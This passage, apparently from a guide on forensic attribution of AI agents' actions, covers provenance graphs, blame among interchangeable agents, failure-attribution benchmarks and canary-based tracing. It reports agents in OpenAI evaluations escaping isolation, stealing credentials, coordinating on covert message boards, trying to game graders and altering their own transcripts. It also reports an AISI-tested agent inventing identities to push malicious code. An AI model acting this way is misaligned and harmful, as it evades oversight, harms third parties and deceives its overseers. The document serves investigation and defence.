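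An investigator who looks only in the job list may miss some of an agent's reminders. When the researchers repeated the same request for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file of tasks that it checks periodically.

When one OpenClaw agent gives a task to a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the task as a message from the "user", so someone who reads only that transcript could conclude that a person ordered the action. The parent agent's transcript contains the call that started the subagent and the task given to it, and the index may also name the parent. The investigator has to follow these links up to the first agent and compare the action with what a person actually asked for.

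### Linking runs in a provenance graph

One run can also influence another without starting it. Suppose opsbot had found the supplier's address in a shared note that a purchasing agent had written the day before. Opsbot's transcript would contain the text of the note, but not who wrote it or why.

A *provenance graph* records such connections. It has a point for each person, run, model call, piece of text and file, and an arrow wherever one of them affected another. PROV-DM, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, provides a general vocabulary for these graphs, including a relation for acting on someone's behalf. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating systems with many agents, adapt it to AI agents. With labels like theirs, part of the graph for the disk email might look like this:

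```
purchasing manager  --delegated-->       purchasing run r-4c02
purchasing run      --wrote-->           shared note
administrators      --delegated-->       opsbot run r-5f19
shared note         --contextualized-->  opsbot's model call
opsbot's model call --invoked-->         sendmail
sendmail            --emitted-->         email to supplier
```

An investigator can start at the email and follow the arrows backwards to both runs and both sets of people. Ordinary system logs can't supply all the arrows. They may show that opsbot opened the file containing the note, but they don't show whether the note affected what opsbot did next.

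The graph can also have too many arrows, because a model's input may contain tens of thousands of words, any of which could have influenced the action it chose. Sardianos and colleagues would narrow this down by looking for similar wording in the source text and the action, and by examining the model's internal calculations where investigators have access to them. They treat the results only as leads. Before claiming that a piece of text caused an action, they would remove the text, run the agent again and check whether the action still happened. They record the agent's own explanation of its behaviour in the graph as a document, with no arrow to the action it describes.

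A graph can also mislead people even when every entry in it is correct. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that a record system can consistently apply a different rule for what counts as "the same thing" than the one its owners declared. For example, a company may regard opsbot as one agent while its logging software assigns a new ID every time opsbot restarts. A search for the current ID would miss everything opsbot did before the last restart, and no consistency check would find an error.

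### When several agents contribute

The usual first test of causation, which lawyers call the "but-for" test, is whether the harm would have happened without a particular agent. It works for opsbot, since nobody else was going to write to the supplier that night.

Checking whether an incident would have happened without a given agent fails to identify the responsible one when agents are interchangeable. For example, three identical agents, A, B and C, might take jobs from a shared queue, and one job might lead A to send a confidential file to an outside address. If A had been absent, either B or C would have taken the job and sent the same file. Removing any single agent would not have prevented the leak, so by this test none of them is responsible, including A, which sent the file.

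Sardianos and colleagues use the term *attribution laundering* for spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until no single agent makes a difference to the outcome. They worry mainly about agents that do this deliberately to defeat an investigation, though they don't report a real case. They acknowledge that the same structure also arises innocently, because companies often keep spare agents so that work continues when one fails.

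The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl devised a better test. In the modified version that Sardianos and colleagues use, the investigator may hold some of the actual facts fixed and then remove the suspect. In the queue example, B and C did not send the file. If the investigator holds that fixed and removes A, nobody sends it, so A is a cause. B and C are not causes because they did nothing the investigator could remove. The investigator also reports how many agents' inaction had to be held fixed, in this case two.

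The answer changes if A and B both sent the file at the same moment. If the investigator removes A and holds B's behaviour fixed, B still sends it, and vice versa. Only removing both prevents the transfer, so the pair is the cause. An older measure gives each agent a degree of responsibility of 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other agents whose behaviour would have to change before this agent became decisive. Here k is 1, so A and B each get one half.

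Investigators can also measure whether the harm depended on individual agents or on the group. Let *v* be the amount by which the probability of harm falls when they remove one or more agents and let the others carry on and adapt. Sardianos and colleagues define a *synergy residual*, ρ:

```
ρ = (v(all agents together) − sum of v(each agent alone)) / v(all agents together)
```

They report it next to the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the members of a group. It imagines removing the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each agent its average contribution to preventing the harm. For three agents the results would be:

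| Arrangement | *v* for each agent alone | *v* for all three | ρ | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of them would do it if the others didn't | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 each |
| The harm needs all three, one after another | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −2 | 1/3 each |
| One does it, and no other would replace it | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The Shapley shares are identical in the first two rows, although stopping a single agent would have prevented the harm in only one of them. The residual distinguishes the two cases. In the queue example, the shares would also assign a third of the harm to B and a third to C, even though neither touched the file, so they can't replace finding out who acted. Sardianos and colleagues keep cause, responsibility and accountability separate in their reports, and cite a study with human subjects in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched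 people's judgements.

All of this assumes that the investigator can find out what would have happened without an agent. To estimate that, Sardianos and colleagues propose rerunning the system many times with the recorded responses from its tools. One rerun would prove little because an agent can behave differently each time, as the OpenClaw researchers found even after fixing every condition they could control. A rerun may also lead to a tool call that has no recorded response because the original run never made it. If the provider has since changed the model, the estimate may be impossible, in which case Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim. Their proposal is still a design, and nobody has calibrated the residual on cases with known causes.

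### Automating the search for the step at fault

Reading transcripts is slow, so researchers have tried using AI models to do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step at fault in each task. They looked for the earliest *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled them by discussion.

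Zhang and colleagues identified the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, when they gave a model the whole log at once. They found the exact step most often when they showed the model one step at a time, but this worked only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

Scores have since improved. Liao, Zhai and colleagues published the latest results in October 2026, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method, EMFA, starts from the point where the failure became visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied information to it. It looks for the place where an error entered and was not corrected, and for loops in which agents kept trying without making progress. It then uses a model to judge which of up to four candidate steps would have saved the task if corrected. Liao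 and colleagues compare EMFA with CHIEF, which previously had the best scores for finding the step.

| Method | Hand-built system (58 logs): agent / step | Automatically generated systems (126 logs): agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% / 4.2% | 29.1% / 19.1% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% / 29.3% | 68.8% / 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% / 32.8% | 66.7% / 50.0% |

On the hand-built system, EMFA found the step in two more logs than CHIEF, out of 58. Both methods did much better than those Zhang and colleagues tested, but GraphTracer, another 2025 method, had already reached 28.0% and 44.4% for the step. EMFA's scores come from using GPT-4o, a fairly old model, but the three newer open-weight models that Liao and colleagues tried did worse.

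Better records also help. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not the full input they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the missing inputs make at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures with complete inputs and descriptions of the systems. Their standard method found the right step 30% of the time with all of this information, and 17% without the inputs and descriptions. Rerunning the system to test candidate steps raised the 30% to 33%. An organisation that wants to trace its agents' mistakes should therefore store the model's inputs as well as its outputs.

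The right answer depends partly on the benchmark's rules for assigning blame. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the original mistake and didn't. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have several contributing steps.

Deliberately inserting errors can avoid arguments over which step to label as responsible. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted a mistake and kept those that then failed, so they knew which step was responsible.

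The inserted mistakes can be recognisable from clues unrelated to the mistakes themselves. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested a simple word-based classifier on 311 runs from one of the systems in Who&When Pro. It looked at each step separately and so couldn't check whether a step contradicted an earlier one, yet it found the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1 found it 59% of the time. Xu and Gao also trained AI models on the benchmark's labels, and these scored almost 100%. Their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when relevant reasoning text was added after the mistake. The models had learned that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, which was a side effect of how the benchmark's creators inserted errors.

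On a different benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of naturally occurring failures. GPT-4.1 found 55% of the natural ones. Anyone choosing a tool for real investigations should therefore ask how it performs on natural failures.

These benchmarks also test how well tools explain failed tasks, which is slightly different from what an investigator usually needs. An agent can do something unauthorised and still complete its task. The investigator then often knows the harmful step already, from a firewall alert or a complaint, and needs to find out what led to it. Automated tools can still help by suggesting which transcripts and steps to read first. Since the best of them picks the wrong step in at least half of the Who&When cases, a person needs to check the suggestion against the logs before anyone treats it as the cause.

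## How the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI

The victim of an intrusion by an AI agent normally can't search the agent's transcripts. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the intruder's actions but didn't know who the intruder was. OpenAI, which had the agents' transcripts, didn't know that they had attacked anyone. The companies connected their investigations on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

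### What Hugging Face could see

On July 16, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems, taken several credentials and read a limited set of internal datasets. The company had concluded that the intruder was an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a framework for security research, that worked through many short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). It didn't know which model powered the agents and didn't name an operator. It had brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement.

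Hugging Face could not identify the intruder's operator even though it had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It used AI models to analyse the log in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests as if they came from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

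On July 27, Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a total of about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The agents had used a sandbox hosted by Modal, a third-party cloud computing service, as a base for the whole campaign. Hugging Face identified the actions from some of the agents' logs, which it recovered from that sandbox while stopping the intrusion. It then matched the commands in those logs with records from its own dataset-processing machines and its API, the interface through which other programs use the platform.

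The recovered logs run from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. Hugging Face's own records could not have covered the whole period, because the agents only entered its production systems on July 11. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later corrected its wording to distinguish the campaign of about four and a half days from the two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The 17,600 actions therefore include many that never reached Hugging Face's systems, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. The total also leaves out any actions Hugging Face couldn't recover.

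The sandbox caused some confusion about who else was involved. On July 29, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an unnamed source who tied the sandbox to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym, the benchmark of hacking tasks that OpenAI had been running. On July 30, Hugging Face corrected its account of the third parties. According to Dubach, Hugging Face explained that an unknown party had set up the application in the sandbox and labelled it CyberGym, and that the application accepted a kind of request that the original CyberGym software doesn't. ExploitGym's maintainers had taken no part in OpenAI's test. Modal stated that the application belonged to one of its customers and that the agents had not compromised its platform.

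A machine's label is just a name somebody chose, so an investigator would need Modal's customer records to find out who ran the application.

In the same correction, Hugging Face softened a claim about motive, which involved the agents reaching the benchmark's answer keys. It now said only that five customer datasets had names and files suggesting a connection to the benchmark's tasks and solutions.

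### What OpenAI took its alerts to mean

OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts about these evaluations before the attack began. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes how its staff interpreted them.

On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a program scanning for open network ports inside the research environment. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation. Its agents were using a package server, which supplied them with software, as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

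The package server failed late on July 4 under the agents' heavy use, which led to another alert on July 5. This time responders found an unauthorised account and signs that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI treated the incident mainly as a security flaw in the server software. It reported the flaw to the software's developer, JFrog, on July 6 and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what it meant. By July 8, agents had found another way to leave each other messages.

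The responders had therefore identified the right evaluation two weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face, but they underestimated what those agents might do next. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

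OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's disclosure. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own systems held records of the attack, but nobody at the company had yet connected them to the disclosure.

On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts associated with the package server. Responders linked the requests to an ExploitGym run and at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and the alert was caused by agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this later activity played no part in the break-in, but investigating it led the company to discover its role in the attack on Hugging Face.

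### The match on July 20

The connection came out of an ordinary courtesy between security teams, which is to warn another company when you find its credentials.

1. OpenAI's responders examined a file that an earlier ExploitGym run had left on an outside storage platform. It led them to a single account there, which agents had been using to store stolen credentials and other material. The account belonged to a user of the platform whose login details had leaked onto the internet.
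2. They preserved the files in the account and found Hugging Face credentials among them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.
3. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in.
4. Hugging Face also reported that the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account had turned up in its investigation.

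Drawing on a talk OpenAI gave in August, Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, treats the third step as the moment the company learned it was responsible. OpenAI's report says more cautiously that the replaced credentials made it *possible* that the two companies were investigating the same incident. That caution is reasonable because each of the three matches, taken alone, has other explanations.

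| Match | What it suggests alone | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials | The intruder at Hugging Face took credentials that OpenAI's agents also had | Two unrelated intruders got hold of the same credentials, or Hugging Face replaced them as a precaution |
| The name of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation | The intrusion involved a server that OpenAI runs | An outsider had taken over the server, or planted its name to mislead investigators |
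| Both investigations found the same storage account | Whoever attacked Hugging Face used the same hiding place as OpenAI's agents | The account's login details had leaked, so unrelated people could have used it |

The three pieces of evidence are much stronger together. If the incidents were unrelated, a second intruder would have had to hold the same credentials, use the same storage account and leave behind the name of OpenAI's server, all within the same few days.

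However, the matches on the storage account and the credentials are not fully independent. OpenAI found the credentials in the storage account, so an outsider who discovered the account could have obtained them too. An investigator therefore can't simply multiply the probabilities of these two matches. The server name adds more evidence because it points to a particular company.

Even with all three, OpenAI could still have been another victim. An outsider could have broken into its research environment and attacked Hugging Face from there, like George using Karen's computer in Lin's example. The transcripts rule out this explanation of the attack because they show the agents planning it and carrying it out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of the agents' records, also found that the agents lost access to Hugging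 Face on July 13, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that the incidents were probably connected, and said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks.

Clubic's *Incroyable, Hugging Face n'était pas la seule victime de l'agent IA d'OpenAI* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realized its role only after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI disputed this without giving details, but the dates it published in August are consistent with the report. Hugging Face had cut off the agents by July 13 and had informed law enforcement by July 16.

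### Which of OpenAI's agents did it

The match identified the company. It didn't identify the models or runs involved, and for those OpenAI had to rely on its own records.

OpenAI found that two models took part. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release, was responsible for most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public, had a smaller part. One GPT-5.6 agent used a leaked login to create a repository on Hugging Face, another ran code on one of Hugging Face's production machines, and another copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one. Different entries in Hugging Face's log therefore trace back to different models.

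OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of runs, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that studies the capabilities and behaviour of AI models, counts each run as one agent. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face couldn't have counted the agents from its side. They shared tools for reaching the internet through the sandbox at Modal, so many runs could appear to come from one place. Hugging Face's summary describes the intruder in the singular, as "the agent".

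Shared credentials made it harder to separate the runs, even for OpenAI. Many research workloads used the same login for the package server, by design, so a record of that login didn't show which run had used it. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads after the alert of July 5, but agents were already passing credentials to one another on a message board, and they continued. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. If one of those credentials later appeared in Hugging Face's logs, the entry would be under an innocent user's name, and any agent that had read the post could have used it.

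Agents also shared what they had stolen. Other agents had uploaded output from Hugging Face's machines to a public dataset, and one run read four of those files. It never connected to the machines, so records of access to them would not have identified the run.

The agents' names on the message board were not reliable identifiers either, because the agents had chosen them themselves. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Another agent with the same task arrived about ten hours later and also took a name beginning with PHASEONE. METR's investigators first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and only learned on their last visit that it referred to an agent. To find out what a named agent did, an investigator has to match the name to a run using the run's transcript.

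The second PHASEONE agent assigned hundreds of tasks to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that came directly or indirectly from this agent. Nobody at OpenAI had put it in charge. The records can show which agent asked which to do what, but hundreds of agents were ready to take over each other's work, so deciding which of them caused the break-in requires the tests for interchangeable agents described earlier.

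### What METR and Redwood Research examined

Most of what outsiders know about individual agents comes from two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI didn't pay them, but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

The investigators worked mainly from two sets of records. The first was a copy of the main message board with about 1.2 million entries, in which they found over 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, which included the model's unedited reasoning. The investigators had seven questions to answer, including which models took part, what their instructions were, how their reasoning developed and whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

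METR found from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the program that scored their answers worked. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Hugging Face had inferred from the commands and the files accessed that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Its logs could hardly have distinguished the two aims, because an agent pursuing either one could run the same commands and open the same files.

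METR describes several limits on its findings:

- The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all of the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The earlier message boards in training and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure were out of scope.
- The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They hadn't seen OpenAI's technical report before publication and don't vouch for it.
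- The datasets lacked a small part of the relevant messages and activity. METR did check that they contained the vast majority, after OpenAI had supplied more data in response to gaps that the investigators pointed out.
- There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". Some of the figures are estimates from automated classification.
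- They couldn't run the internal research model, so they had no way to test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that, apart from places marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

METR also found that some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, so it is unclear how far anyone can trust such records.

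These limits affect some findings more than others. The figure of about 700 attackers depends on how the investigators classified the agents' activity, and a different method might give a different number. OpenAI's agents certainly broke into Hugging Face, because both companies provided evidence of it. The findings about which models were involved and what the agents' motives were depend on OpenAI's data alone, though outsiders have now examined much of it.

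### If OpenAI had stayed silent or kept no logs

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* observes that OpenAI supplied the part of the story that Hugging Face couldn't. Hugging Face might still have made some progress in tracing the break-in without OpenAI's help. If the server name in its evidence included OpenAI's domain, or if somebody recognised the name, Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI to explain. Police could have demanded connection records from Modal and the storage platform, which might have led to OpenAI's network.

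If OpenAI had kept its logs but said nothing, the accounts in the evidence would first have led investigators to victims or bystanders: Hugging Face users whose credentials had leaked, a customer of the storage platform, and a customer of Modal. The server name would have been the best lead, but OpenAI could plausibly have replied that somebody must have broken into its server, and Hugging Face had no transcripts to test that answer against.

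OpenAI could also have accidentally destroyed the evidence. On July 20 its responders shut down software the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and began to rebuild the affected systems. If the responders had emptied the storage account before copying its contents, they would have had no Hugging Face credentials to report. Hugging Face's reconstruction also depended on logs it happened to recover from somebody else's sandbox.

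If OpenAI had been willing to help but had no transcripts or copy of the message board, it could have confirmed that the package server was its own and that ExploitGym evaluations were running at the time. It might have suspected its agents, especially after the alerts of June 27 and July 5. But it could not have shown which model or runs were involved, or what they were trying to do, and it would have struggled to rule out an outside intruder who had taken over the same server.

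## Tracing an unknown agent from outside

Hugging Face had a log of thousands of actions, and OpenAI was willing to talk. But someone who gets an unexpected email from an agent usually has only the email and perhaps a website or an account name, and can't make anyone hand over records.

### Agents that wrote to strangers

On September 2, 2026, Schneier published two emails whose senders described themselves as AI agents. The first sender, "Tenner", claimed to be Anthropic's model Claude running on a rented server, with 24 hours to turn $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet into $10. It had supposedly set up the mail server itself.

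The email linked to a web page whose name contained the server's IP address, and anyone can look up which company an IP address belongs to. That company probably has a record of the customer but is unlikely to show it to a stranger. If Tenner really was using Claude, Anthropic has an account on file too. Both companies may therefore know something about the operator, but neither had reason to connect its customer with the email Schneier received.

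The other email came through an outside mail service, according to a note at the top, with an invitation to verify the sender on a website. Such a check can show that whoever controls the website also sent the email, but not who that is. When a reader of his blog suggested that a person might be pretending to be an AI, Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both emails "read like AI speak". Their style is weak evidence of an agent, since people also paste chatbot text into their own emails.

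Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, got a similar email in late February. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, the sender introduced itself as Claude Sonnet, an agent with a lasting memory, and discussed his recent paper about AI consciousness. Shevlin posted about the email on social media. It took most of a month for Alexander Yue, a Stanford student, to come forward as the agent's builder. He had written it in 306 lines of code, given it web access and a limited credit balance, and told it to decide for itself what to do. The agent had also emailed researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Shevlin wrote back, but according to Yue the agent couldn't read the reply, perhaps because of an error, so Shevlin couldn't have learned anything by questioning it.

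Scott Shambaugh had more evidence to work with, because the agent that attacked him in February 2026 worked in public. He helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. Shambaugh rejected the proposal. 404 Media reports that the agent then published a blog post accusing him by name of "gatekeeping".

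Willison took the row of crustacean emoji on the account's profile as a sign of OpenClaw. This probably identified the software, but not who was running it, since anybody can install OpenClaw. Outsiders also couldn't be sure that an agent had written the post. 404 Media wrote of an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that plenty of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, had come from humans posing as AI. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's follow-up on the forensics, still described the agent as "of unknown ownership".

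The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and he switched between models from different providers. Even if Shambaugh had persuaded one provider to search its logs, those logs might have covered only part of the agent's work.

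Shambaugh therefore got an explanation but no name. Anonymous confessions are also hard to check. The person confessing could post from the agent's account to support their claim, but this would only show that they control the account now, not what instructions the agent had when it wrote the attack.

### Invented identities on GitHub

These senders presented themselves as AI, but in July 2026 an agent being tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) invented several people.

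AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models attempted hacking challenges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model providers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

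In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

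GitHub could see the accounts, the proposed code and the comments. It presumably also had the network addresses behind them, but the agent had disguised where its traffic came from, so the addresses would not have led to AISI. GitHub could still judge what an account had done without knowing who was behind it. After AISI contacted it, GitHub confirmed that the agent's actions had broken its terms, helped remove what the agent had left behind and worked with AISI to notify the users the agent had contacted. Mondaq reports that GitHub also suspended the agent's account.

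AISI discovered its own involvement from internal evidence. On July 28, three days after the behaviour started, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff found the GitHub proposal while reviewing the agent's activity. If AISI had missed the traffic or not disclosed what it found, the maintainer would have had only some suspicious accounts and no reason to suspect a government laboratory.

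Counting accounts would have misled an outside investigator too. A single agent used several identities. It also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed, so one account could represent several runs. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A recipient in this position should save copies immediately, since the page may change by the next day.

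### Planting text that a provider can search for

Chocron and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on the operator confessing. They define *agent attribution* as determining, from an observed interaction with an AI agent, the operator responsible for deploying it, but their method finds the operator's account at the model provider.

The method uses a *canary*, a distinctive string or pattern placed where the agent will read it. An agent normally passes what it reads to its model, so the canary ends up in the provider's log under a customer's account.

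Five parties are involved: the agent, its operator, the model provider, the victim and an *authority*, such as a police force or a company with the standing to make requests. Victims can't ask the provider themselves and report to the authority instead, which limits the number of searches and makes abuse harder. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider answers honestly and doesn't warn the operator of an investigation, but they assume nothing about the operator's honesty.

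A trace would go like this:

1. The authority judges from the victim's report whether the operator is likely to be filtering what the agent reads, and chooses a canary to suit.
2. It places the canary and notes the time. The canary can go into a reply to the agent or onto a page the agent is likely to visit, with a trigger that records when something reads the page.
3. It sends the canary and the time to the providers that take part in the scheme.
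4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active around that time.
5. A provider that finds a match can warn or suspend its customer, or give the account details to the authority if the law allows it.

The time window keeps the search manageable because the amount of work depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the provider's archive.

Placing the canary is easy if the agent reads its replies. Yue's agent didn't, so a canary in Shevlin's answer would never have reached a model. The authority has to guess where such an agent will go next and place the canary there. An agent that harasses one person keeps coming back to that person, and one that works through a list of a company's employees is fairly predictable. Sometimes, though, the authority only knows what kind of target the agent prefers. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully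 tested placement by prediction.

Some websites already plant text to detect agents, which is simpler than tracing them. The sender of the second email to Schneier claimed to have surveyed 257 sign-up forms on a social network and found eight with an instruction meant only for AI models, such as a request to solve a sum. If a form comes back with the sum solved, a model probably filled it in. The website's owner still doesn't know whose model it was, because no provider is searching its logs for the form.

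### A worked example

Suppose an unknown agent keeps sending complaints to a shop. The authority asks the shop to reply at 14:02 with the line "Your reference is copper lantern orbit mustard", and asks a provider to search for those last four words.

A computer picked each word at random from a list of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, there are 2⁴⁴ possible strings, or about 17.6 trillion. Say the provider searches 10 million logs, each with 10,000 positions at which the string could start. If the logs consisted of random words from the same list, the expected number of accidental matches would be:

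```
(10,000,000 × 10,000) / 2^44 ≈ 0.006
```

A match would then almost certainly come from the shop's reply. But people and models don't write random words. A natural four-word phrase, such as "please check order again", could appear in thousands of logs, while four unrelated words may never appear together by accident. The 0.006 figure is therefore only a rough guide, and the authority should reject any string that reads like ordinary language.

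Copying is a bigger problem, and a longer string doesn't solve it. The shop's own email assistant might process the reply, an employee might paste it into a chatbot, or the agent might post it somewhere that other agents read. Each would put the exact string in another log. Agents also tend to send the whole conversation so far with every model call, so one run can produce dozens of matches.

The provider can deal with most of this by looking at the matches in context. Any match from before 14:02 is accidental, so searching the preceding hours will show how common accidental matches are. Among the later matches, the right session should also contain the complaints the shop received.

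In some cases the authority may not need to plant anything, because the logs that Chocron and colleagues describe include the model's output as well as its input. If the agent's software sends that output unchanged, a provider could search the logs for an unusual sentence from the agent's email. For Tenner's email, the provider would have to exclude logs from after Schneier published it, since anyone could have pasted the text into a chatbot by then.

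### How well it worked in tests

Chocron and colleagues recovered nearly all of the exact strings, with almost no false matches, when nothing interfered with them. They tested on chats and forum threads that a model had generated from 42 scenarios. Yue had no apparent reason to filter what his agent read, and neither does a company whose agent has simply gone wrong, so these easy conditions may hold for many of the agents that bother strangers.

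The strings did much worse when a second model reworded incoming messages before they reached the agent's model. Only about 20% survived, although an appendix to the paper gives a survival rate of around 60% under rewording.

To handle operators who reword text, Chocron and colleagues use *semantic canaries*, which are patterns of meaning or style, such as a habit of speech or the layout of a web page. A small trained model searches the logs for them. A single pattern is weak evidence, so the authority plants several, and the provider reports a session only if it contains at least a set number of them.

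| Setting | Patterns planted / needed for a match | Sessions found, no filter | Sessions found, text reworded | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated chats | 20 / 7 | about 100% | over 97% | about 1% |
| Web pages | 5 / 3 | nearly 100% | 82% | none in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking challenges | 7 / 5 | 100% | 84–97% | 3.8% |

For the hacking challenges, the lower figure is for a filter that was given more information about the possible patterns. The false-match rate there was measured on 150 unmarked sessions, and Chocron and colleagues say they chose the detection threshold after seeing the results. Forum threads were harder than chats because they contain more text, and so more accidental patterns. Keeping false matches to about 1% meant finding only about 73% of the marked threads.

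The web tests also showed that a canary can be lost without any attempt at evasion. Many agents clean up a page before passing it to the model, which can strip out anything hidden in the page's code. Visible text survived simple clean-up methods almost untouched, and when a model decided what to keep, each visible string still got through more than 60% of the time. An authority that doesn't know how an agent reads pages should therefore put the canary in visible text.

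At the size of a real provider, even low false-match rates would produce many wrong accounts. With a million sessions in the time window, a rate of 1% produces 10,000. Even the clean result for web pages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.04%, or some 430 wrong accounts in a million. Chocron and colleagues propose that the provider rank the matches and give a short list to human reviewers, but the largest search they timed covered only 13,000 sessions.

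Repeating the test would reduce false matches. If the authority plants different patterns on two days and the false matches are independent, a false-match rate of 1% falls to 0.01%, or 100 accounts in a million. But they may not be independent, because a customer whose ordinary conversations contain many of the patterns could match on both days, just as a busy agent can match every firewall alert.

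### What a determined operator can do

An operator who expects canaries can filter out anything that might be one. Chocron and colleagues therefore make canaries from things the agent needs for its task, such as a filename or a case number. They argue that the operator then can't remove the canaries without harming the agent's work.

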